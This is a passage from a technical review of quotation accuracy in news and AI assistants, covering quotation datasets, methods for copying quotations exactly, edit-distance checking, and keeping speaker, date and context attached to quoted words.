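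Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2023) built *NewsQuote* to help fact-checkers find experts who had already spoken on a subject. Their program searched COVID-19 news for 352 verbs that often introduce someone's words, such as "said" and "tweet", and produced 24,031 quotation-speaker pairs. By their rough count, 81% are paraphrases, so only about 4,600 contain any words in quotation marks. One person screened the 2,236 examples in the test set and removed faulty ones, but the other 21,800 or so did not get this check.

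Automatically extracted quotation datasets can contain serious errors if nobody checks them. The Minho Quotation Resource has 500,000 quotations from business news published between 2008 and 2012. *An Update to the Minho Quotation Resource* (2021) reports that the most common organisation in the dataset is "Chief Executive", because the extraction program had swapped job titles with employers. The dataset also lists 131,860 speakers, which may be too high because the program did not standardise the spelling of names.

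Extraction programs have improved since then. The best one that Zhang and Liu tried in 2021 scored 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes a method that identified the right speaker for 94.5% of quotations in a collection of 22 English novels, partly by considering many quotations together. News is different because an article can quote anyone, not just a fixed cast of characters. A novel's quotations also cannot be inaccurate, since the printed words are the only record of what the characters said.

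### What a news archive can prove

A newspaper quotation goes through at least three steps before it reaches one of these collections: someone speaks, a reporter writes down the words, and a program copies them from the article. Comparing an entry with the article checks only whether the program copied the words correctly.

The usual scores have the same limit. *Quootstrap* (2018), the method that supplied Quotebank's training examples, counts an error when the program credits a quotation to a different speaker than the article does. A program that extracted the false "turncoats" quotation from *The New York Times* and linked it to Pierre Poilievre would therefore be scored as correct.

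Repetition is weak evidence too. Quotebank's search page, for example, lets users look for quotations that appeared in at least 500 articles, but all 500 may have copied one news agency's report, which would make them a single source. Several reporters who each heard the speech and printed the same words would be much better evidence, but an article count does not distinguish between the two cases.

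A quotation's absence from a dataset is also weak evidence that it is fake. For example, Meredith Broussard's genuine words in *The Future of Truth* came from a radio interview, which a collection of newspaper articles could easily miss.

A news archive is still useful for finding when and where a remark was made. If a newspaper printed Varga's remark in March, she cannot have made it for the first time in September. If two newspapers print different versions of one sentence, at least one has probably changed it, unless they translated it or she said it twice. The checker then needs the transcript to find out what she said.

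### Quotations matched with transcripts

In *QUOTUS*, Niculae, Suen and colleagues (2015) matched 267,737 different press quotations of Barack Obama with transcripts of 2,274 public speeches he gave between 2009 and 2014. Their program aligned each quotation with the speech word by word, allowing for small differences. In his 2010 State of the Union address, for example, Obama said that television pundits reduce serious debates "to silly arguments". One outlet printed "into silly arguments", a harmless error.

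The researchers wanted to know which parts of a speech each outlet chose to quote, so they did not label whether a change mattered. Their data also cannot be used to calculate a rate of misquotation. The program kept a quotation only if it resembled something Obama had said in the previous seven days, which would have excluded most invented quotations. It also left out quotations shorter than six words.

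Later researchers have had to rebuild parts of the collection. *RA-MTR* (2025), a study of how to pick quotable sentences from long documents, went back to the linked articles and transcripts to build 2,698 examples, about 1% of the number of quotations that Niculae and colleagues had matched. Each example includes the newspaper's text around the quotation and the original paragraph.

A newer test, *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025), also includes quotations that nobody said. Models were given long transcripts of the US Congress and asked to find where a quotation occurred. Some of the quotations differed slightly from the transcript, for example by using "U.S." instead of "United States". Across ten transcripts from 1989 to 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected 95% to 100% of the quotations that were absent from the transcript.

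This is good evidence that a model can notice when a transcript doesn't contain a quotation. It is weaker evidence about distorted speech, because a program generated the changes and the model only has to locate the words. A model could correctly find Varga's sentence from the version with "waste" without reporting that the wording was different.

McCammon needed this test because the official Congressional Record is lightly edited and does not quite match the recordings. Other source records also contain errors. *C-QUERI* (2025) contains 3.3 million utterances from congressional hearings, which a program separated automatically. In a hand check of 5,000, the program had separated 302 incorrectly, running 226 together with other text and breaking up another 76. If two people's utterances run together, one person's words can end up under the other's name. The error rate ranged from under 1%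 for one Congress to about 15% for another.

Human correction improves machine transcripts but takes time. For *PolInterviews* (2025), a collection of German politicians' broadcast interviews, two research assistants reviewed and corrected every machine transcript. The dataset gives a speaker and a timestamp for each sentence, so a checker can find the sentence in the recording.

*Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* (2026) relies instead on a program that runs more than 80 automatic checks on new speeches every week. They test for faults such as a misspelling of a secretary's name, a speech stored twice, a speaker label left inside the text, or a date that doesn't match the source page. These checks make the record more dependable, but they don't compare it with later newspaper reports or model outputs about what a secretary said.

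### Collections that mark false attributions

A few collections do record whether some quotations are genuine. *QuoteKG* (Kuculo, Gottschalk and Demidova, 2022) contains 880,878 quotations in 55 languages from Wikiquote, a site where volunteers collect the words of well-known people. It marks 13,104 of them as misattributed or falsely claimed, including the remark, often credited to Albert Einstein, that insanity means doing the same thing repeatedly and expecting different results.

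The verdicts come from Wikiquote's headings. The program marked a quotation as false if volunteers had put it under "Misattributed" or a similar heading in another language. The researchers did not recheck each case. The other 98.5% of quotations are not confirmed as genuine, since volunteers may not have noticed some false ones yet.

QuoteKG can also record a date and a note about the source, such as a book or a press conference. Kuculo and colleagues found such notes for only 43% of the versions they collected (71% in English and 26% in German). A note can help a checker find the right speech, but it usually won't include the sentences before and after the quotation.

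The collection groups translations of the same remark by similarity of meaning, so "We can do this" and "We will make it!" can both be grouped as translations of Angela Merkel's "Wir schaffen das". In a hand check covering eight people, the grouping missed one of 34 matching pairs and made no false matches. This helps with translated quotations, but it could also hide an alteration, because a slightly changed version of a remark might end up in the same group as the original.

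Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *QUILL*, built a collection of 32,022 famous quotations in English and Chinese to help models choose a suitable one for a piece of writing. Three annotators used search engines to check 100 quotations from each of its three parts. They accepted a quotation only if it was authentic and its author or source was correct. By majority vote, 99 of the English quotations, 97 of the modern Chinese and 98 of the classical Chinese passed.

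These results are encouraging, but the samples were small and the method was not fully independent. The English quotations came from BrainyQuote, AZQuotes and Goodreads. Such sites may copy from one another, so a web search can find several pages repeating the same mistake. Checking quotations against the original book or speech would be a stronger test.

Xiao and colleagues also scored models that are now old. One of them, GPT-4o, produced a real quotation 79% of the time, but the quotation's author or source matched the one named in the surrounding text only 23% of the time. A system that took quotations from the new collection scored 100% on both measures, which was almost guaranteed because the scoring first looked up each quotation in that same collection.

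Berman and colleagues drew their test of authorship from a general collection of 500,000 quotations. They discarded any quotation that the collection listed under more than one name, which probably removed many disputed attributions. They then checked 200 of the quotations they kept and found two with the wrong author. They also asked models to summarise the context of a quotation without asking for its author. GPT-5.1 named nobody in 47% to 65% of its answers, depending on the quoted person's race and gender.

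The clearest labels for checking quotations come from science. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,404 examples of a text making a claim about a research paper. Most are paraphrases, as in the medical studies of "quotation accuracy". The labels show whether the cited paper supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it. But the researchers grouped partly supported claims with unsupported ones, so a small slip counts the same as a reversal. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no comparable public collection of altered quotations from politicians.

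### Headlines that change what a speaker meant

*Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) studies distorted quotations in headlines. In one Korean article, a financial expert warned that without healthy public finances "we may end up like Greece". The headline left out the condition and turned the warning into a prediction, quoting the expert as saying that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon.

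The researchers sampled 2,000 articles from Naver, a South Korean news service. Two journalism students compared each quotation in a headline with the quotations in the article. They labelled the headline quotation "contextomized" if its meaning had changed and "modified" if only its wording had. After eight rounds of training over two weeks, the students had an agreement score of 0.93. The researchers left out headlines that repeated a quotation exactly, which left 814 with a changed meaning and 786 without.

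The detection method also learned from a much larger set of articles without labels:

1. For each headline quotation, the program picked the most similar quotation in the article as its likely match. It dropped the article if the similarity was below 0.75, because the headline might be distorted.
2. It picked another quotation from the same article as a "hard negative". This one was on the same subject but said something different.
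3. It trained a model on 69,020 articles to give the headline and its match similar vectors, and to move the headline's vector away from the hard negative and from quotations in other articles.
4. A small classifier then compared the vector of each labelled headline with that of the closest quotation in its article, and predicted whether the meaning had changed.

The third step is called contrastive learning. For each headline, the model tries to reduce this loss:

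loss = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ ( exp(sim(h, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

h is the headline's vector, h⁺ is its match and h⁻ is a hard negative. The sum covers all the articles in a training batch. "sim" measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how much small differences count. The loss is low when the headline is much closer to its own match than to any other quotation.

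The method achieved an F1 score of 0.77, where F1 combines the share of flagged headlines that are distorted with the share of distorted headlines that are flagged. This is a modest result, because a program that flagged every headline would get about 0.67 if the score covers only the distorted class, as is usual. On another measure, which is easier to interpret, the method would rank a distorted headline as more suspicious than a harmless one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

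The hard negatives mattered most, since F1 fell to 0.67 without them. A common mistake by the program was to flag headlines that fairly combined two quotations. For example, a headline about "prison-like conditions" and "poor food" drew on two complaints in the article, but the program compared it with only one.

The model is now a historical baseline, and current models may well do better. But the task may still be difficult for them, as it was for the judges that Ramnath and colleagues tested on conversation summaries.

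The "contextomized" label also covers less than its name suggests. The researchers removed exact matches, so the quotations with this label are altered ones whose new wording changes the meaning. The data therefore provide little evidence about exact quotations that mislead because context is missing. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes an AI answer that did this. It correctly copied the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right", but on the source page the sentence was one of the statements in a multiple-choice question. The page did not indicate whether it was true.

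Song and colleagues also compared headlines only with the articles below them. If the reporter had misquoted the expert in the article, a headline that repeated the mistake would have passed. The researchers point out that a match does not show that the quoted remark is authentic.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. About 300 are labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context. The label also covers claims on which sources disagree, so it does not isolate the misleading ones.

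The verdicts also concern whether a claim is true, not whether somebody made it. A politician's false statement would count as refuted even if the newspaper had quoted it perfectly. The annotators removed personal opinions and predictions, so the dataset would leave out Varga's view of the night trains and her promise about the summer.

### What each collection records

| Collection | Exact words | Speaker | Date | Surrounding passage | Verdict |
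|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotebank | As printed | Chosen by a program | Of the article | Yes | No |
| DirectQuote | As printed, full clauses only | For most quotations | Of the article | Paragraph | No |
| NewsQuote | About a fifth have quotation marks | Yes | Of the article | Three sentences | No |
| QUOTUS | As printed and as transcribed | Obama only | Of the article and the speech | Full speech | No |
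| QuoteKG | As given on Wikiquote, often translated | Yes | For some quotations | Source notes only | Some marked as misattributed |
| QUILL | As given on quotation websites | Author or source | No | No | Hand check of 300 |
| Korean headlines | Headline and article versions | Not labelled | Not labelled | Quotations in the article | Meaning changed or kept |
| AVeriTeC | No, annotators rewrote the claims | Yes | Of the claim | Evidence from the web | On truth, not wording |

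QUOTUS would be the best starting point for a proper test, because it has both the newspaper's words and the speech. Journalists could label a sample of its altered quotations by the type of change and whether it altered the meaning. They would also need to add back the quotations that matched no speech, since some may be invented and others may be real remarks from interviews. Without them, a program could score well and still accept something Obama never said.

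## Methods for keeping the words exact

Finding the right article does not ensure that a model will quote it exactly. In an answer about the refuse strike in Birmingham, Perplexity misquoted the British union leader Sharon Graham, although it linked to a BBC article that contained her real words. According to the EBU, it changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

Developers can prevent misquotation by having ordinary software copy the words so that the model never writes them, by training the model to quote more exactly, or by comparing each finished quotation with its source. These methods protect only the wording, so the speaker, date and context need separate checks.

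### Copying by construction

A model can point to a passage instead of writing it out. Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, a 2024 guide by an engineer at a company that designs medical devices, describes a simple version:

1. Software cuts the source documents into paragraphs and gives each one a unique reference.
2. The model receives the paragraphs with their references.
3. The model writes an answer and gives the reference of each paragraph it wants to quote.
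4. Software discards any quoted text that the model wrote and inserts the stored paragraph. If the reference does not exist, the quotation is invalid.

The system's design ensures that the quotations in its special boxes are exact, and all of them were in a test of 60 questions. About 92% of the quotations were relevant. Willison, a software developer, called the approach a great idea but tricky to build, because it needs elaborate prompts and code.

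Anthropic now offers a similar feature for its Claude models. According to its guide, *Citations*, software splits a document into sentences, the model marks the ones that support each claim, and the software extracts their exact text. Developers can also choose their own divisions, which suits transcripts. For example, they could keep a whole answer by Ellen Varga, the made-up transport minister, in one block, so that the software always inserts both sentences.

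Anthropic guarantees that each citation produced by its citations feature points to a real passage in the documents provided. The guarantee does not cover the model's own prose, so the model can still misquote someone there. The model may also leave a claim uncited, and the feature cannot cite scanned pages without extractable text.

When Anthropic (2025) announced the feature, Endex, a customer, said it had reduced "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. This is weak evidence about quotations, because the figures come from a product announcement and combine two kinds of error.

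*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) tested a similar design on bibliographic data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions and produce a full reference for each. It did this in three ways: using web search alone, writing out entries it found in a database, and choosing database entries that software copied straight to a file. The table gives averages from three runs.

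| Result | Web search | Model writes the entry | Software copies the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Incomplete | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced unfamiliar names with more common ones, much as a model might change Varga's "poor use" to "waste". Once it had the database, it stopped getting details wrong, even when it wrote the entries itself, but it often left details out. Direct copying fixed the omissions but did not help the model choose the right paper. Similarly, a quotation system could insert Varga's exact words about buses into an answer about trains.

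Pointing can also produce quotations that are too long. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer clinical questions from hospital guidelines, either by copying sentences or by giving line numbers for software to fill in. GPT-OSS-120B recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers with line numbers, compared with 83% when it copied. But its average answer grew from 45 to 109 words, and the share of its words that were also in the reference answers fell from 79% to 54%.

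Ive and colleagues consider line numbers the strongest method because a missing instruction could harm a patient. Three clinicians found no major omissions in 96 of the line-number answers. Extra text matters more in news, where a reader usually wants one sentence. The reference answers consisted of selected lines, which may have favoured the line-number method. The scores measured overlap with those answers, so they don't show how often the models changed words while copying.

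### Training a model to quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to support its answers with quotations from web pages. The researchers first collected about 5,000 good examples by having people rate answers from an earlier model. Each answer had a fixed format that separated the claim, the document's title and the quotation.

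After brief training on examples that raters had approved, the model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time on new material. Constrained sampling, in which software allows only words that continue a real passage in the document, could prevent the remaining errors.

The researchers also asked people to compare pairs of answers, and used 33,242 rated pairs to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. They used this model to train GopherCite further and to choose the best of up to 64 attempts at each question. Raters found the best system's answers both plausible and supported by their quotations 80% of the time on factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that needed an explanation. These figures rose to about 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the 30% of questions it was least sure about.

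An earlier version, which used constrained sampling to keep the words exact but had no special training, met the same standard on only 21% of the explanation questions. The reward model received only the quotation, not the rest of the document, so it could not have penalised a quotation of Varga that left out her promise to keep the trains if passengers returned.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried to make models quote from memory. Their method, Quote-Tuning, had a model write several answers to each question and scored them by how much text they shared with Wikipedia:

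QUIP = 25-character strings in the answer that appear in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character strings in the answer

They paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and trained the model to prefer the first. Direct preference optimisation, the training method, reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) ÷ π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) ÷ π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the question, y⁺ is the answer with more copied text and y⁻ is the other answer. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the original model's probability. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the answer with more copied text.

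Training raised Llama 2 7B's average score from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those used in training. Generating 32 answers with the original model and picking the highest-scoring one gave 50.4%, but took much more computation per question.

The score measures copying in general, so a high score does not mean that a quotation is exact. A 100-character sentence contains 76 strings of 25 characters. Replacing a four-letter word in the middle with another changes 28 of them, so an otherwise exact sentence would still score 63%. The method also does not show readers which words come from Wikipedia or from which article.

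GopherCite and Quote-Tuning are now mainly of historical interest. Pointing features such as Anthropic's do GopherCite's job of attaching exact passages to claims, and newer training methods usually teach models to copy from supplied documents. For example, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, used the same preference training as Quote-Tuning but needed only 365 examples. They measured both how much an answer copied and how long the copied runs were:

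coverage = Σ|f| ÷ |A|, density = Σ|f|² ÷ |A|

|A| is the length of the answer and |f| the length of each copied run. Perplexity's version of Graham's remark has 14 words, eight of them in runs of three, one and four that match the BBC's wording if "cannot" counts as "can't". Its coverage is 8 ÷ 14, or 0.57, and its density is (9 + 1 + 16) ÷ 14, or about 1.9. An exact 14-word quotation would have a coverage of 1 and a density of 14, so density shows the damage much more clearly.

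The trained models were 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier methods on FaithEval, a test in which a document may contradict what the model learned in training. This shows they followed the document more closely, but the test did not measure whether they quoted it exactly.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, extended the idea of controlling a model while it writes. Their add-on, CopyGen, notices when a model has started to copy and proposes a longer passage from the source. At each step, it compares the model's score for the source's next token with its score for the strongest alternative:

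margin = score of the source token − score of the best alternative

CopyGen adds a small learned correction to the margin and keeps copying while the total stays above zero. In tests on contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings, it raised the share of exact outputs from 52% to 70% for three small models. When the researchers had also trained the models on the tasks, the share rose from 91% to 95%. CopyGen also made generation about 15 times faster, because it can output a long passage in one step.

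Some errors that it corrected resemble misquotation. A model that had to copy a laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence, just as a model quoting Varga might stop before her promise. Simply forcing a model to follow the source did not help on average, because the model still had to decide where the passage began and ended. Even the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 56% of the contract answers exactly right, but it also had to choose the correct clause and format the answer, so not all of its failures were copying errors.

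### Checking a finished quotation

A program can check a quotation from any model if it has the source text. A basic version works like this:

1. Normalise both texts. Ignore capital letters, extra spaces and the style of quotation marks, and treat "can't" and "cannot" as the same. Keep numbers and words such as "not".
2. Search the source for the whole quotation. If it is there, accept it.
3. If not, find the passage that most closely matches the quotation.
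4. Calculate the word-level edit distance, which is the smallest number of words to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other.
5. If the passage is clearly the intended one, correct the quotation from the source. Otherwise, remove the quotation marks and check the sentence as a paraphrase, or delete it.

The program can do steps 3 and 4 together by filling in a grid. D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the quotation and the closest passage ending at word j of the source:

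D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

The value of c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they don't. D(0, j) is 0, which lets the passage begin anywhere in the source, and D(i, 0) is i. The smallest number in the last row is the edit distance.

Graham's remark gives this result:

| Perplexity | BBC | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Our members cannot | our members can't | 0 |
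| withstand | afford | 1 |
| (nothing) | to have | 2 |
| drastic | savage | 1 |
| pay | pay | 0 |
| reductions | cuts | 1 |
| of up to £8,000 | of up to £8,000 | 0 |
| without any compensation | with no mitigation | 3 |
| 14 words | 16 words | 8 |

The distance is therefore eight, or 57% of the quotation's length. It would be nine if the program treated "cannot" and "can't" as different. Comparing the quotation with the BBC's full sentence, which begins "The bottom line is that", would give a distance of 13, even though leaving out those five words is harmless.

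The £8,000 figure and the matching structure show which passage Perplexity was quoting, so a program could restore the BBC's wording. Removing the quotation marks would be a poorer solution because the two versions differ in meaning. "Compensation" suggests a payment, whereas "mitigation" could include other ways of softening the cut, and "drastic" is milder than "savage".

### Why close matches can be worse

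Many published checkers accept a quotation that is merely close to the source. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) allows edits to up to 15% of the copied text, with a maximum of ten. Others use a similarity score, such as this one from *YourBench* (2025), here on a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = 2 × shared words in the same order ÷ (words in the quotation + words in the passage)

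The program uses the passage with the highest score. For Graham, that passage is the 13 words ending in "£8,000", for a score of 2 × 8 ÷ (14 + 13), or 0.59. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging whether research papers are new, uses a similar formula and accepts scores above 0.6. *ChemQuests* (2025), a collection of chemistry questions and answers, requires 80% similarity.

The table applies these limits to Graham's remark and two other altered quotations, counting whole words. In one, Perplexity changed "are not up for negotiation" to "remain unmet" in the European Parliament's remark about membership criteria. The calculation uses the EBU's English translation and assumes that the rest of the 19-word quotation was correct. The other is a made-up example that changes Varga's promise from "I will keep them" to "I will scrap them".

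| Quotation | Edits | Edits allowed at 15% | Similarity | Result under all three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham | 8 | 2 | 0.59 | Rejected |
| European Parliament | 2 | 2 | 0.94 | Accepted |
| Varga | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | Accepted |

All three limits reject the quotation that mostly keeps its meaning and accept the two that change it. Allowing fewer edits would not solve this, since changing one word can reverse a promise. Close matches are useful for finding the right passage, but only an exact match should count as a correct quotation. Once the program has found the passage, it can copy the words from the source.

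A quotation labelled "exact" may still be wrong. The checker in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) uses that label for any quotation with a similarity of at least 0.8, which would include the false version of Varga's promise if her real promise were the whole passage. The checker also compares a quotation with the whole passage instead of the closest part, so a perfect 20-word quotation from a 100-word passage would score only about 0.33 and be labelled "inaccurate".

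### Cuts, translations and faulty sources

Even a search for exact words can reject good quotations and accept bad ones. A quotation with a legitimate ellipsis does not appear in the source as one continuous string. *GRACE* (2026), a project on questions about Canadian law, handles this by sorting quotations into six groups:

- **Exact:** every character matches.
- **Normalised:** the text matches after the program ignores spacing and emphasis.
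- **Cleaned:** it matches after the program also removes quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation.
- **Assembled:** it joins separate fragments, all of which appear in the law.
- **Partial:** at least half of the fragments appear.
- **Unsupported:** none of the other descriptions fits.

The project discards questions with partial or unsupported quotations. Its "assembled" group suits statutes, where a quotation may join a section's opening words to one of its subparagraphs. Quotations from speech need a stricter rule, because the BBC's *Panorama* edit of Donald Trump's speech used only genuine fragments and would pass. A news checker should also require the fragments to be in order, limit the distance between them and show an editor the omitted words.

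Searching a transcript can wrongly confirm a very short quotation. The single word "stupid" may appear in a long transcript even if the speaker was talking about something else.

Translated quotations need a source in the original language. In the comedy quotation it took from Radio France, Gemini made four edits to the French, changing "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »" to "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non". The EBU's report translates Gemini's version once with "Nazi hello" and once with "Nazi salute", so a program comparing the two translations would report a difference that Gemini did not create.

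Two outlets can also transcribe the same speech differently. If Varga says "they loses money", one newspaper may print her exact words and another may correct the grammar. A checker that has only one of the articles will reject a quotation copied faithfully from the other. A checker that has both could accept either version, but only a recording can show which one matches what she said.

None of these methods can correct an error already in the source. A pointing system that used the *New York Times* article with the false Poilievre quotation would have copied it exactly, and a checker would have accepted it. Whenever possible, the source should be a transcript or recording of the speech.

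### Cost and coverage

| Method | Exactness | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by construction | Guaranteed for inserted text | Preparing the documents, and sometimes overlong quotations | Quotations in the model's own prose |
| Training | More likely, but not guaranteed | Training examples and access to the model | Occasional changed words |
| Checking afterwards | Guaranteed if only exact matches pass | Rejected quotations and some human review | Quotations with no available source |

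Anthropic says its feature for pointing to source passages slightly increases the amount of text the model has to read, but it does not charge for the quoted text as output. The human work needed for training varies widely. GopherCite needed tens of thousands of human ratings, while Long and colleagues generated their training examples automatically.

Checking needs very little computing. Comparing Graham's 14 words with a 5,000-word article takes 70,000 small calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The bigger drawback is losing material. ChemQuests kept 952 of 1,550 generated questions and answers, or 61%, after its automatic check. A manual review of a tenth of these suggested that more than 95% were accurate. Some of the discarded answers may have been correct but worded differently. In a news answer, that would be a good reason to remove the quotation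 marks but keep the statement.

When an assistant has the source, the safest method is to have software insert quotations directly from it, then check any quotations the model writes itself against the source. An assistant answering from memory has no text to copy or check against, so it should either find a source before using quotation marks or paraphrase and say that it cannot confirm the wording.

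## Methods for keeping the speaker, the date and the context

A quotation can match its source word for word and still be attributed to the wrong person. In 2025 the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about Ukraine's minerals deal, and ChatGPT answered that Volodymyr Zelensky had called it "balanced and fair". According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, the words came from Yulia Svyrydenko, Ukraine's economy minister at the time. The article that ChatGPT cited correctly named her as the speaker. A program that only searched the article for "balanced and fair" would have found the phrase and accepted the quotation.

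### A record for each quotation

Software can check who said something only if it keeps the speaker's name with the words. A quotation record stores the words together with the facts a reader needs to interpret them. This is the record for the remark by Ellen Varga, the made-up transport minister:

| Field | Entry | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "The night trains are, in my view, a poor use of public money." | Changed wording |
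| Speaker | Ellen Varga | Credit to the prime minister |
| Role at the time | Transport minister | A later job title, or "a railway expert" |
| Date spoken | 4 March | A claim that she said it in September |
| Occasion | Parliamentary committee hearing | A claim that she said it at a rally |
| Preceding question | About last year's railway accounts | Use of the remark as an answer to something else |
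| Neighbouring sentences | "If passengers come back this summer, I will keep them." | A missing condition |
| Source | Committee transcript, with a link to the passage | A quotation nobody can check |

The speaker's role needs its own field because people change jobs. Svyrydenko praised the deal before she became prime minister in July 2025, so a later answer could wrongly report that Ukraine's prime minister had praised it. In the EBU study, ChatGPT called Olaf Scholz Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg NATO's secretary general after both had left office. A vague description can also hide a speaker's interests. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

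The record is useful only if it survives when a retrieval system cuts documents into chunks. For a transcript, the system could work like this:

1. Software cuts the transcript where the speaker changes, so that each answer stays whole.
2. It copies the speaker, role, date and occasion into every chunk, and leaves a field blank if the transcript does not give it.
3. It stores the preceding question and links each chunk to its neighbours.
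4. If a user asks about a particular person or period, the search filters by those fields before it compares meanings.
5. The model receives the whole record, and software copies the words, name and date from it into the answer.

News articles are harder to process, because a program has to work out the speaker, date and context from the text and can get them wrong. For example, it may take the article's publication date as the date of the speech, which may have been days earlier.

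### Making a sentence stand alone

Some systems store single sentences, and many of these make little sense alone. For example, a reader who sees only "I will keep them" cannot tell who will keep what. Decontextualisation means rewriting such a sentence so that readers can understand it without the rest of the document.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, gave the task a formal definition. If s is a sentence and c is the text before it, a rewritten sentence s′ is valid if it meets two conditions:

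- Readers can interpret s′ with no context.
- s′ without context is true in exactly the same circumstances as s in context c.

Annotators applied this definition to sentences from the English Wikipedia. They first decided whether small edits could make a sentence stand alone. If so, they replaced pronouns, completed names, deleted linking words such as "for instance", and added phrases such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". In the training data, 60% of the sentences needed such edits, 31% already stood alone, and the annotators judged the other 9% impossible to fix.

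Choi and colleagues then trained models to do the same and scored them with SARI, a measure that compares a model's edits with people's. It scores added and deleted words separately:

precision = the model's edits that people also made ÷ all the model's edits

recall = the model's edits that people also made ÷ all the people's edits

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a person rewrites Varga's promise as "If passengers come back this summer, Ellen Varga will keep the night trains", which adds five words. A model writes "If passengers come back this summer, I will keep the trains", which adds two of those five. The model's precision for additions is 1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.57.

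The best model, T5-11B, had a similar weakness. It often left out words that people considered necessary, with a recall for additions of only 0.31 against a precision of 0.69. Its F1 for additions was 0.43, compared with 0.56 for a human annotator. In 100 pairs of rewritten sentences, two of the researchers judged 67.5% of the model's versions and 78.5% of the human ones to be sufficiently and correctly decontextualised.

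People seem to like such sentences. When raters compared answers to 150 questions, they preferred the human-written decontextualised sentence to the original sentence by 730 judgments to 426, and to the full paragraph by 850 to 456. Nobody tested what the raters learned from the answers, so these preferences do not show that they understood the decontextualised sentence better.

The definition leaves out some things that matter in reports of speech, including implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. If a committee member asked Varga to guarantee the future of the night trains and she replied, "I support our railways," most listeners would hear a refusal. A rewrite that meets the definition could drop the question, making her answer sound like support.

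The definition also assumes that readers know when and where the original appeared, so "this summer" can stay in the rewritten sentence, even though someone who reads it next year will think of the wrong summer. A pilot study also found news articles substantially harder to decontextualise than Wikipedia articles.

Annotators in the pilot found the page title crucial and the section headings often necessary, which is a good reason to copy both into every chunk of text stored for retrieval. They needed the whole document for 10–20% of the examples. In a preliminary experiment, decontextualising sentences before adding them to a search index made finding answers more efficient.

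A decontextualised sentence is a paraphrase, however few words have changed, so it does not belong in quotation marks. An assistant can avoid this problem by leaving the quotation alone and putting the context around it: 'Speaking about the night trains on 4 March, Varga said, "If passengers come back this summer, I will keep them."'

*Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) used a model from Choi and colleagues to prepare claims for fact-checkers. If the model classified a sentence as unable to stand alone, the system left it unchanged. That would be a poor rule for quotations, because those that cannot stand alone are the most likely to mislead. A news assistant should show the surrounding passage instead.

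In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) had a model choose the missing information before rewriting anything. The model split the text into small units of meaning, marked the unclear ones, and looked for other units that explained them. With GPT-4o, this method scored 0.50 on SARI, compared with 0.37 for a simple prompt and 0.52 for T5-11B trained on about 11,000 examples. About 84% of the explanatory units it chose were relevant, but an irrelevant unit could add the wrong name or date to a quotation.

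### Enough detail but no more

Adding context can also create errors. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) examines this problem in fact-checking, where programs often split an answer into very short claims and check each one. A claim about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson may seem supported if the program finds a page about another Ann Jansson. The claim needs a detail that identifies her, but each added detail must also be verified.

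A "molecular fact" has to satisfy two criteria. Decontextuality means that the claim has only one interpretation when it stands alone. Minimality means that, among all the rewrites m that achieve this, the system should choose the one that the most documents support:

best rewrite = the m with the largest |E(m)|

Here E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m. For example, most reports of the hearing would support a sentence about "Ellen Varga, the transport minister", but far fewer would support one that adds that she "once ran a bus company", even if that is true.

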